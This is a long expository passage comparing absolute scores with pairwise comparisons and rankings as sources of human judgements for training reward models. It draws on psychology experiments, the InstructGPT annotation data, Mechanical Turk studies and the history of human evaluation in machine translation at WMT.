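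Other psychologists dispute the theory. *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) objects that it predicts most of people's choices but not how long they take to make them. The same critics found that people are more accurate after a large jump between tones. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the theory does predict this, though it underestimates the effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two further experiments as evidence against a role for relative judgement in the task. Stewart and colleagues allow that people may vaguely remember absolute magnitudes, since listeners in older experiments carried over a bias from the previous day's set of tones.

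The dispute is about the mechanism; the influence of earlier items is much better established. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment in which that influence was absent. A coarser scale doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, found strong effects of order when people only had to sort stimuli into categories.

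Scoring responses differs from judging tones in several ways. Tones in these experiments vary along one dimension, while a response can be accurate but rude. Annotators also have more time, can reread a response, and have written instructions about what counts as good. But nobody tells them the correct score after each response. In tone experiments without feedback, people's answers are biased towards several earlier tones, not only the last one. In scoring, this bias would appear as drift.

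If annotators behave at all like these listeners, a score given to a response on its own is already partly a comparison. The annotator judges the response against whatever she read before it, perhaps a response to an unrelated prompt, and the data don't record that influence. In a side-by-side comparison, she judges it against another response to the same prompt, and the data show which one.

### Errors in comparisons

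Comparisons still contain a good deal of noise. Trained InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and from this figure it is possible to estimate how often an individual annotator departs from the common view. Suppose that all pairs are equally hard, that annotators judge independently, and that each has a probability *p* of choosing the response that most annotators would choose. Two annotators agree if both choose it or neither does:

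*p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726*

The solution above one half is *p* ≈ 0.84, so an annotator sides with the more common view in about 84% of comparisons.

In practice some pairs are much harder than others, which lowers the estimate. At the other extreme, suppose that annotators all agree on the easy pairs and choose at random on the rest. Agreement of 72.6% then implies that about 45% of pairs are easy, and that an annotator sides with the common view only 72.6% of the time. The true figure lies between 73% and 84%.

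Agreement between people does not show how much of their disagreement comes from values and how much from random error. To separate the two, the same person has to judge the same pair twice. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs of paintings for each specialist, with at least ten other pairs in between. Even with both paintings in view, specialists gave the same answer only 78.3% to 93.3% of the time, depending on the person. They also sometimes preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A, which happened in 0.1% to 4.5% of the sets of three paintings that the researchers checked.

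Text comparisons can be harder still when the texts are close or the question is vague. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a study in which four annotators read 60 pairs of texts about immigration to the United States and judged which text in each pair expressed more fear or worry. Their agreement was relatively modest after allowing for chance. The study deliberately used pairs on which two scoring methods disagreed, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary pairs, but a reward model also has to learn from contested ones.

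Comparisons can also introduce biases of their own. Individual specialists in the painting study chose the painting labelled A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time, which may reflect a preference for one position on the screen or the way the pairs were arranged. Some specialists never called a tie, while one did so on 25.7% of pairs. This resembles a difference in how people use a rating scale, since each specialist had to decide how large a difference was worth reporting. Because OpenAI dropped tied pairs from InstructGPT's training data, an annotator who declared many ties would have contributed fewer pairs from each prompt than one who always picked a winner.

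## Less noise against less information

A comparison of two responses has two possible outcomes, while scoring both on a 7-point scale has 49, so scores seem to provide more information. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, appears to confirm this because processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. If people compared two responses by privately scoring each and subtracting, their comparisons could never be better evidence than the scores.

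In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested whether people compare two items as if they had scored each one and subtracted the scores. They also worked out how much more reliable comparisons must be than scores to make up for giving less detail.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

For each task, the researchers recruited 100 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them 20 cents each. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to choose between two items at a time. They then converted each worker's numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

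Five of the seven tasks had true answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and judging image search results, the "error" is how often workers disagreed with one another. In their 2015 follow-up, Shah and colleagues gave somewhat different figures for the same seven tasks.

| Task | Error when comparing, 2014 | Error when scoring, 2014 | Error when comparing, 2015 | Error when scoring, 2015 |
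|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

Comparisons had lower error than scores on all seven tasks in 2014 and on six in 2015. Differences in how harshly workers score can't explain this, since a worker's harshness cancels out within their own answers. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by first scoring each one, so the data processing inequality does not apply.

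But the advantage is often small. The largest gap in the 2014 figures, on city distances, shrank from 29 points to 3 in the 2015 figures, and Shah and colleagues do not explain the change where they present the new figures. The tagline task is the closest to InstructGPT's, since workers judged short texts for originality, clarity and relevance. The two formats differed by only 2 points on that task, and the format that did better in one paper did worse in the other. Workers choosing at random would disagree 50% of the time, so the 2015 figures show that the actual workers barely agreed about taglines in either format.

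Workers also finished the comparison tasks sooner, with a median time of 31 seconds against 70 for ages and 251 against 342 for taglines. But those who compared gave half as many answers. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, list the number of responses in six of the tasks, which works out at five choices per worker for ten photographs or ten taglines. Individual comparisons were therefore not consistently faster than individual scores, taking about 6 seconds against 7 for ages but 50 against 34 for taglines.

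### What a comparison leaves out

To weigh reliability against detail, Shah and colleagues use two formulas:

*score = quality + error*

*comparison = sign of (difference in quality + error)*

The sign is plus if the first item wins and minus if the second does. The second formula is the Thurstone model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927. Its errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

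Recording only which of two responses won loses more information the further apart they are in quality. Suppose the error in a comparison has a standard deviation of one point. If the responses are nearly equal, estimating the gap between them from wins alone takes about 1.6 times as many judgements as estimating it from the noisy differences. If they are 2 points apart, it takes about 7.6 times as many, and at 3 points nearly 70 times. At 3 points the better response wins almost every time, so a long run of wins looks much the same as it would if the gap were 4.

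*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) uses climate change content as an example. Rating a denialist's content as harmful and an expert's as reliable may take no effort, but deciding which of two good explanations to recommend is harder and more instructive. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that comparisons can be far more effective than ratings once the top contenders are clear. InstructGPT's responses to a prompt often came from similar models, so many of its pairs were probably close. Comparisons lose the least information on close pairs, but annotators also choose wrongly most often on them.

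People may also be able to report how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes a dataset in which people stated how much they would pay to get the better of two responses. Training on these amounts instead of ordinal data reduced the mean squared error for reward differences by about 56%, which suggests that the amounts contained real information. People were still comparing responses, so the result is stronger evidence for recording the size of a preference than for scoring responses separately.

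### How low the noise must be

The error in a score has standard deviation σ_c, and the error in a comparison has standard deviation σ. A researcher collects *n* judgements of *d* items. If the judgements are scores, the average squared error per item is *σ_c² × d/n*. With 10 items and 100 scores, each item gets 10 scores, and averaging them cuts the squared error to a tenth of a single score's.

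For comparisons, Shah and colleagues consider the best possible method of estimation and its error in the worst case. This error also shrinks in proportion to *d/n*, but a penalty for recording only the winner multiplies it. They could not calculate the penalty exactly, so they proved that it lies between a lower limit, b_ℓ, and an upper limit, b_u. Both depend on σ and on *B*, the furthest that any item's quality can lie from the average. In the 2015 follow-up, Shah and colleagues state that comparisons give the smaller error when

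*b_u(σ, B) × σ² < σ_c²*

and that scores do when

*b_ℓ(σ, B) × σ² > σ_c²*

Comparisons are better if their squared noise, multiplied by the largest possible penalty, is below the squared noise of scores. Scores are better if the squared noise of comparisons, multiplied by the smallest possible penalty, is above that of scores. If neither condition holds, the result does not determine which is better. The numbers of items and judgements do not affect which is better, because *d/n* appears in both errors and cancels.

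The result assumes that each item has a single true quality and that errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large for everyone. It also treats a comparison and a score as equally expensive. The researcher has to know σ and *B*, collect many judgements, and spread them evenly over all the items or all the pairs. The formula for scores leaves out severity, so scores pooled from different annotators will be worse than it predicts.

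The limits are also very far apart. In the 2014 paper by Shah and colleagues, the upper limit is about 10,000 and the lower about 0.00002 if *B* equals σ. Comparisons are then certain to be better only if scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and scores are certain to be better only if comparisons are about 240 times as noisy as scores. Any realistic annotation project falls in between. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the limits need tightening. Their result shows that a threshold exists and what it depends on, but is little help in finding it.

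The experiments also do not prove that a comparison is less noisy than a score. The 2015 paper treats this (σ < σ_c) as a reasonable assumption, but the 2016 journal version gives only the weaker σ < √2 × σ_c. The experiments compared one direct choice with the difference between two scores, which contains both scores' errors and so has a noise standard deviation of √2 × σ_c. A comparison can therefore be less noisy than that difference but noisier than a single score.

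### Combining several people's answers

Shah and colleagues also checked how well each format recovered the true answers in three of the tasks. They drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the quantities from the workers' combined answers, and repeated this 100 times.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, scores |
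|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for a random one. Comparisons gave the better order every time, even though five workers comparing items gave half as many answers as five workers scoring them. Scores were very slightly better at recovering the number of spelling mistakes, a task on which the two formats had similar error rates.

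The distance results should be read with caution. A rank correlation of 0.085 means that the scores put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. That matches the error rate in the 2014 paper, but it's hard to reconcile with the 20% error rate in the 2015 paper, which repeats the correlation.

According to Fageot and colleagues, most published findings favour comparisons, and the only exception they know of is Wang and Shah's work on miscalibrated reviewers. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgements in each format on items with known answers, to see how noisy each format is before choosing one. OpenAI could not have followed this advice directly, because open-ended prompts have no known best response. It would have needed a substitute for known answers, such as the majority view of several annotators.

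### Subjective tasks

If people compared items by privately scoring each one, their direct choices would follow the same pattern as choices converted from scores. Rastogi and colleagues tested this on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the circles. For each pair of items, they measured how often one beat the other among the 2,017 direct choices and among the 1,671 converted ones. They then shuffled the choices between the two groups many times. Only about 0.3% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the original one (p = 0.003), so the two kinds of choice almost certainly differ.

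They also tested each task separately and concluded that the difference was larger in the more subjective tasks, which they said included ages, taglines and search results. Those three had the lowest p-values, at 0.001, 0.083 and 0.187, against 0.514 to 0.75 for the other three. But only the result for ages passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and a person's age has a true answer, so the task is a weak example of a subjective one. A p-value also depends on the amount of data, so it is a poor measure of the size of a difference. The pattern is suggestive at best. Even a clear difference would show only that people judge differently in the two formats, not which format is more accurate.

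The painting study offers better evidence on a subjective task. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely each specialist's ranking of the paintings matched the group's consensus. The correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for rankings based on comparisons, and from 0.714 to 0.870 for rankings based on scores. But the specialists spent about fifteen times as long comparing as scoring, so some of the improvement may come from collecting more judgements.

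### Counting what a ranking yields

Ranking reduces this drawback because it lets an annotator compare many pairs at once. The table covers the shortest and longest lists that InstructGPT's annotators ranked.

| | Four responses | Nine responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the ranking | 6 | 36 |
| Possible orders without ties | 24 | 362,880 |
| Most information in such an order | 4.6 bits | 18.5 bits |
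| Most information in 7-point scores | 11.2 bits | 25.3 bits |
| Texts to read for one ranking | 4 | 9 |
| Texts on screen if every pair appears separately | 12 | 72 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Ranking four responses picks one of 24 possible orders, which takes log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. Scoring each response from 1 to 7 picks one of 7⁴, or 2,401, possible combinations, which takes 11.2 bits.

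These figures are upper limits, and annotators may supply much less information. The score figures assume that annotators use all seven grades equally often. An annotator who gives only 4s and 5s supplies at most 1 bit per response, less than a ranking supplies in either case. Mistakes reduce the information further. The upper estimate from InstructGPT's agreement figures is that an annotator sides with the common view in 84% of two-way choices. At that rate, each choice carries only about 0.37 bits about that view.

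A 7-point scale also cannot put nine responses in strict order, because some must share a score. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that fairly few ratings on a coarse scale can put items roughly in order, but a finer order takes many more, even when raters make no mistakes. For that finer order, comparisons require fewer judgements than ratings.

### Why ranking saves labour

To rank nine responses, an annotator reads the prompt and the nine responses. If she judged all 36 pairs on separate screens, she would see each response eight times and the prompt 36 times, and she would make 36 decisions. Sorting takes fewer decisions because if she judges A better than B and B better than C, she need not compare A with C. In the worst case she still needs at least 19, since nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways and 18 two-way decisions can distinguish only 262,144 of them.

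Shah and colleagues note that choices become noisier as the number of options grows, and they cite Saaty and Ozdemir's (2003) recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven. The longest lists that OpenAI asked people to rank had nine options.

### Why the pairs are not independent

The saving comes from pairs that nobody judged separately, so those pairs add no new evidence. If an annotator judged each of the six pairs among four responses independently, there would be 64 possible outcomes. Only 24 of these form a ranking. The other 40 contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which would show that the annotator was unsure or inconsistent. A ranking can't show this because it can't contain a circle.

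One mistake in a ranking can also affect several pairs. If an annotator misreads the worst of nine responses and puts it first, she gets eight pairs wrong. If eight people had each judged one of those pairs, they probably would not all have made the same mistake.

When Rastogi and colleagues break rankings into pairs for their statistical tests, they use each item in at most one pair to get independent pairs. This gives two pairs from a ranking of four and only four from a ranking of nine. Even then, the pairs are independent only under a particular model of how people rank. This method discards a lot of information, since a full ranking places every response relative to all the others. But a ranking of nine still gives far less information than 36 separate comparisons. InstructGPT's training data contained as many as 1.2 million pairs, but they came from about 33,000 rankings, and a reward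 model can overfit if it trains on the pairs as though each were a separate judgement.

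## Evidence from machine translation, where both formats were tried

Machine translation researchers have judged their systems with scores, then with rankings, then with scores again. Most of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which began as a workshop in 2006. Each year, research groups translate the same texts and people judge the results. Because WMT uses these judgments to compare finished systems rather than train them, it can average the judgments over many sentences. A smaller study from 2018 collected scores and comparisons for the same translations, trained reward models on each type of judgment, and used those models in reinforcement learning.

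### From five-point scores to rankings

At the first WMT, annotators scored translations from 1 to 5 for fluency (how well the text reads) and adequacy (how much of the original meaning it keeps). In 2007 the organisers kept these scores but also had annotators rank several translations of the same sentence, with ties allowed, and rank translations of single phrases within a sentence. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) broke the rankings into pairs and reported annotator agreement in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*.

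| Judgement | Agreement between annotators | Kappa | Agreement with own earlier answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, 1–5 | 40.0% | 0.250 | 63.0% | 0.537 |
| Adequacy, 1–5 | 38.0% | 0.226 | 57.4% | 0.468 |
| Ranking of sentences | 58.2% | 0.373 | 74.9% | 0.623 |
| Ranking of phrases | 69.3% | 0.540 | 82.5% | 0.738 |

Rankings did better than scores on every measure. The annotators had no clear instructions for assigning scores, and some made up their own rules. Their fluency and adequacy scores were also so closely correlated that the annotators probably weren't judging two separate things. WMT dropped the five-point scores in 2008 and used rankings, usually of five translations, until 2016. It broke each ranking of five into ten pairs, much as OpenAI later did with InstructGPT's rankings.

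### Correcting agreement for chance

Kappa measures how far agreement rises above the level expected from guessing:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

For fluency, WMT assumed chance agreement was one in five, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.25. A pair from a ranking has three possible outcomes (better, worse or tied), so chance agreement is one in three and kappa is 0.373.

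These chance levels assume that annotators use every option equally often. If they instead gave a 3 to 45% of translations and a 4 to another 45%, two annotators would match about 41% of the time by luck, and an observed agreement of 40% would mean a kappa of about zero. This form of kappa also treats scores of 4 and 5 as complete disagreement, the same as scores of 1 and 5. In comparisons, such near misses occur only when one annotator marks a tie and the other doesn't.

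Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)*

The expected disagreement is what would result from pairing judgements at random from the whole collection. For scores, researchers usually square the difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It works with any number of annotators, even if some skip items.

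Even so, an alpha for scores can't be compared directly with an alpha for comparisons. Suppose two annotators score translations on a fine scale with an alpha of 0.5, and both quality and errors follow bell curves. If a researcher turns their scores into comparisons by checking which of two translations each annotator scored higher, the annotators will agree on two thirds of the pairs. That gives an alpha of only 0.33, even though their errors haven't changed.

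Alpha also depends on how much the translations differ in quality. If their quality has a standard deviation of one point and each score has a random error of the same size, alpha for the scores is about 0.5. If the translations vary only half as much, alpha falls to 0.2, even though the annotators are just as careful. WMT's 2007 figures avoid part of this problem because both formats used output from the same competition. They are reasonable evidence that ranking worked better than unexplained five-point scores, but the size of the gap means little.

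### Back to scores, and on to errors

Even with ranking, agreement on English-to-Czech translation fell from a kappa of 0.46 in 2011 to 0.17 in 2013, when paid crowd workers did part of the work. Rankings also made a system's result depend on its competitors. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive ESA* that several earlier translation studies found that people judge an output differently when a strong or weak one appears beside it. A ranking of this year's systems also cannot show whether they are better than last year's.

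In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues proposed a return to scores. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk rated translations on a continuous scale, and the researchers used the workers' own answers to detect careless work. For example, they included deliberately damaged translations, which a careful worker should score lower than the originals. Removing unreliable workers raised kappa for self-consistency by up to 0.101. When the researchers also standardised each worker's scores, kappa between workers rose by up to 0.144.

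WMT tried this method, called direct assessment, alongside rankings in 2016 and made it the official format in place of rankings in 2017, five years before OpenAI published InstructGPT. The change is weaker evidence for scores than it may seem, because much of the improvement came from excluding careless workers, which researchers could also do with rankings.

The next change came from doubts about crowd workers as judges. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark each error in a translation and grade its severity, a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The resulting order of systems was very different from the one based on crowd workers' scores. The professionals also rated human translations clearly above machine output, while the crowd workers had placed some of them below it.

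MQM is slow because annotators must sort each error into a category. In 2024 WMT adopted a shorter version, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators highlight errors, label each one minor or major, and then score the translation from 0 to 100. The instructions tell annotators that the relative order of the scores matters and that better translations must score higher. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the language pairs judged in the 2025 competition. The other two used MQM.

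Judgements are still subjective when annotators mark errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) introduces another error-marking method, RATE, and compares the errors that different groups found in the same material. WMT's ESA annotations covered 21% of the errors found with RATE, while a separate set of ESA annotations covered 52%. Both ESA sets used the same basic method, so much of the difference must come from the annotators and how they worked.

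### Scoring several translations at once

For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) uses a protocol called contrastive ESA, or cESA. Annotators again mark errors and score from 0 to 100, but they see several translations of the same document side by side. The scale now moves in steps of 5 and has a written description for each of five bands. A score of 45 to 60, for example, means the translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. Annotators can also return to earlier screens and change their answers.

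Zouhar and colleagues tested the protocol with professional translators on output from nine English-to-Japanese systems and a human translator. They varied only the number of translations on the screen. In the table, disagreement is the average difference in points between two scores for the same translation. The last column shows the gap between the highest and lowest average scores among the ten sets of translations.

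| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with own earlier score | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 16.5 |

Showing annotators three translations at a time saved 31% of their time and gave the lowest disagreement between them, and Zouhar and colleagues recommend that number. The time saving is clear, but the reduction in noise is less so because disagreement is measured in raw points, without correction for chance. The overall distribution of scores stayed much the same, according to Zouhar and colleagues, but the average scores of the best and worst translations moved closer together when annotators saw translations side by side. With three on screen, disagreement fell by 15% and the gap between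 those averages fell by 17%. Annotators may have agreed more partly because they made smaller distinctions.

A separate trial showed annotators one translation at a time and compared the old ESA instructions and scale with the new ones. The new versions reduced disagreement between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points, nearly as much as showing three translations instead of one did. A badly explained scale can therefore make scores less consistent, which may partly explain the 2007 results.

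Scoring translations side by side brought back a little of the neighbour effect. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. This drop is small compared with the differences between most systems, and WMT can still average the scores directly, which rankings don't allow.

Direct averages need some care if systems are judged on different texts. According to WMT, the 2026 competition planned to judge weaker systems less and less as results came in. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) handle the resulting gaps by treating each score as the sum of the system's quality, the text's difficulty and a random error. They estimate quality and difficulty from the scores they have, predict the missing scores, and then average over the same texts for every system.

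### Scores and comparisons of the same translations

When WMT changed its format, it usually also changed its annotators, instructions or quality checks. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler compared the formats more directly in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An earlier project had failed to improve an online shop's translation system with 148,000 star ratings from users, apparently because the ratings were unreliable. Kreutzer and her co-authors investigated how to collect more reliable judgements and whether reliability affected the trained system.

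They translated German sentences from TED talks into English with two systems, one trained on general text and one adapted to the talks. They then chose 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed greatly in automatically measured quality. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students compared the translations in each pair and could answer that they had no preference. All the students were fluent in both languages, and none saw a human translation for reference. The researchers showed 200 of the translations and 100 of the pairs twice to measure how consistent each student's judgments were.

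| Judgements included | Scores: alpha between annotators | Pairs: alpha between annotators | Scores: self-consistency | Pairs: self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as given | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| All, scores standardised | 0.28 | | 0.40 | |
| Most consistent annotators only | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Most disputed items removed | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

(The last two rows use standardised scores.)

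Before the scores were standardised, the two formats were about equally reliable between annotators. Individual students were more self-consistent when comparing, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Standardising the scores gave a statistically significant improvement. Comparisons have no equivalent correction, because they don't reflect how harshly each annotator scores.

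The higher figures come from discarding data. The researchers reached 0.51 by keeping the eight most self-consistent of the sixteen students who gave scores, and 0.39 by keeping five of the fourteen who made comparisons. Removing disputed items raised agreement more for comparisons than for scores, though removing such items is bound to raise agreement.

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) later used the filtered figures to make a stronger claim in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. They cite 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that the common belief that comparisons are easier "turned out to be false" for machine translation. They attribute the 0.39 to removing disputed items, but in the 2018 results it comes from removing inconsistent annotators. The students found comparing slightly easier, rating its ease 5.7 out of 10, against 4.8 for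 scoring.

Those two figures are also poor evidence that the scores were more reliable, because alphas from different formats aren't directly comparable. In the bell-curve example, annotators with an alpha of 0.51 for scores would have an alpha of about 0.34 if a researcher converted their scores into comparisons. The students who made comparisons reached 0.39. For the unfiltered data, a standardised alpha of 0.28 converts to 0.18, and the students who made comparisons reached 0.24. The conversion is rough because it ignores "no preference" answers and assumes randomly paired translations, while Kreutzer and her co-authors chose pairs that differed in quality. The conversion can't prove that the comparisons were less noisy, but it removes the apparent lead for scores.

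### What the trained systems learned

The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of judgement. For the scores, they standardised each student's ratings, averaged them across students, and trained the model to predict the average. For the comparisons, they used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one translation beats another depends on the difference between their hidden scores. They trained the reward model to predict the share of students who preferred each translation, so a pair that divided the students gave a weaker signal than one they all agreed on.

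Because 800 translations are very few, most of the training examples came from another 90,000 translations with automatic scores. The researchers also trained reward models with an automatic metric in place of the students. They tested all the models on 1,314 new translations by correlating the predicted rewards with the translation edit rate, which measures how many changes it takes to turn a translation into a human one. A good translation needs few changes, so a correlation closer to −1 is better.

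| Source of the judgements | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic metric | −0.257 | −0.131 |
| All students | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Most consistent students | −0.234 | −0.126 |

Scores worked better in every row. Human reliability cannot be the main reason, because the advantage is just as clear in the first row, where the judgements came from an automatic metric and contained no random errors.

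The test probably favoured scores. It measures whether the reward model can order translations of different sentences, and scores contain some information about that, since a student might give both translations of an easy sentence a 5 and both translations of a hard one a 2. Each comparison was between two translations of the same sentence. In reinforcement learning, it matters more which of several translations of one sentence is best. The score model also had 800 separate training targets from the TED material, while the comparison model had 400.

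The effect of removing inconsistent students is easier to understand with the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average of *k* judgements from the reliability of one:

*reliability of the average = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)*

Filtering sharply raised individual reliability, but the researchers lost much of the benefit of averaging. If every student judged every item, averaging sixteen scores with an alpha of 0.28 would give a reliability of 0.86, and averaging eight scores with an alpha of 0.51 would give 0.89. For comparisons, the same estimate falls from 0.81 with fourteen students to 0.76 with the best five. This matches the table, where filtering helped the score model a little and slightly hurt the comparison model.

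Finally, Kreutzer and her co-authors used the reward models to train the general translation system further. They evaluated the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and ran each reinforcement learning experiment three times.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original system | 27.0 |
| Reward model from students' comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model from students' scores | 28.1 |
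| Reward model from automatic comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model from automatic scores | 28.2 |
| Unlimited direct access to an automatic metric | 32.5 |

Both reward models improved the system, but the one trained on scores improved it by 0.3 points more. The gap was about as large when an automatic metric supplied the judgements. Using students' judgements instead of the metric's lowered the results by at most 0.1 points, while limiting the feedback to 800 translations lowered them by more than 4. With so little data, the number of judgements mattered far more than the errors in them.

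The experiment shows that a reward model trained on human scores can improve a language system, and that averaging and standardisation can make scores good enough for this. It can't show which system people would have preferred, because nobody judged the final translations by hand. OpenAI's papers had not tested whether scores could be used this way. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence complained in 2020 that researchers recommended comparisons for summarisation and language modelling without evaluating their reliability. That is somewhat unfair to Ziegler and Stiennon, who both reported agreement, though neither measured comparisons against scores.

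### Studies that favour relative judgement

Elsewhere in language research, direct comparisons of the two formats have tended to favour relative judgement. Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments on the fluency and clarity of computer-generated text. In each pair, one experiment asked evaluators to rate texts on a scale, and the other asked which of two texts they preferred and how strongly. Evaluators were more consistent with themselves and agreed more with each other in the preference experiments. Differences between systems also explained more of the variation in their answers, so the researchers could tell more of the systems apart.

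This last measure is useful because evaluators can agree closely by giving everything a similar score, which makes the systems hard to separate. The preference versions did better on both agreement and separation. However, evaluators also expressed how strong their preference was, not just which system they preferred.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) tested a different format in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. In best-worst scaling, an annotator sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If the items are A, B, C and D, and the annotator picks B as best and D as worst, five of the six pairs are settled and only the order of A and C is unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times people picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

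Annotators judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one condition, twenty people scored each term on a nine-point scale. In the other, which used best-worst scaling, ten people picked the most positive and most negative terms in each of 6,414 sets of four. Each condition produced 64,140 answers. The researchers repeatedly split the answers into random halves, calculated the terms' scores from each half, and compared the two resulting orders. The correlation was about 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings.

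Both methods collected the same number of answers, but each best-worst question showed four terms, so annotators saw each term 80 times under best-worst scaling and only 20 times under the rating scale. By the Spearman-Brown formula, four times as many ratings would raise a reliability of 0.95 to about 0.99, so the extra exposure could account for the whole advantage of best-worst scaling. Reading four single words takes only a moment, but an annotator judging four long responses would have to read four times as much for each answer.

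*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) kept numerical scores but showed evaluators several computer-generated texts together. Evaluators scored each text relative to a reference text, choosing their own numbers on an open-ended scale, a technique called magnitude estimation. The paper found these ratings more reliable and consistent than those from traditional methods. Although the method's name suggests ranking, the result supports side-by-side scoring at least as much as it supports asking evaluators to rank the texts.

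### Why the results differ

Side-by-side display is the most common feature of the formats that did well. RankME, cESA and the preference experiments all showed people more than one text at a time, and all three recorded numbers of some kind. Kreutzer and her co-authors also suggest that their students were more consistent with themselves when comparing because the second translation gave them more information. But annotators at the first WMT found it hard to keep a steady standard even though they saw several translations on the screen while scoring, so display can't fully explain why some formats did better.

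Standardising scores narrows the gap between them and rankings. Direct assessment depended on standardisation, and in the 2018 study it raised alpha by 0.05. A study that compares rankings with raw scores therefore understates how well scores could perform in a project with enough data per annotator to standardise them.

Either format can have an advantage when the texts are close. Students in the 2018 study struggled to choose between translations that were similar or equally bad, and some of their disagreement came from pairs where there was no good reason to prefer either one. An annotator who scores can easily give two such translations the same number, but the reward model can't learn from equal scores which is better. The 2018 researchers deliberately chose pairs with large measured differences, whereas many of InstructGPT's pairs were probably close.

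The reliability of each judgement matters less when an item receives many of them. In the 2018 study, averaging sixteen scores turned weak individual judgements into a fairly reliable target, and each term in the sentiment study received at least twenty judgements. Most of InstructGPT's responses had one annotator, so the reliability of each judgement mattered more. Averaging scores as the 2018 study did would have required many times as much annotation per response as the single rankings OpenAI collected.

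## How a ranking becomes a scalar reward

To turn rankings into rewards, OpenAI trained a network to give each response a number, and adjusted the network until the differences between the numbers predicted which responses annotators preferred. The formula that links a difference to a choice comes from psychology and statistics and is much older than language models. A fixed rule, such as three points for first place and none for last, would have treated every step between neighbouring ranks as equally large.

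### From choices to distances

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. A person who compares the same two samples many times does not always prefer the same one. He explained this by supposing that the excellence a person sees in a sample varies from one look to the next, following a bell curve around its most common value. This variation rarely reverses the order of two samples that are far apart in quality, but often does if they are close. The proportion of times that one sample wins can therefore be used to calculate how far apart they are in quality.

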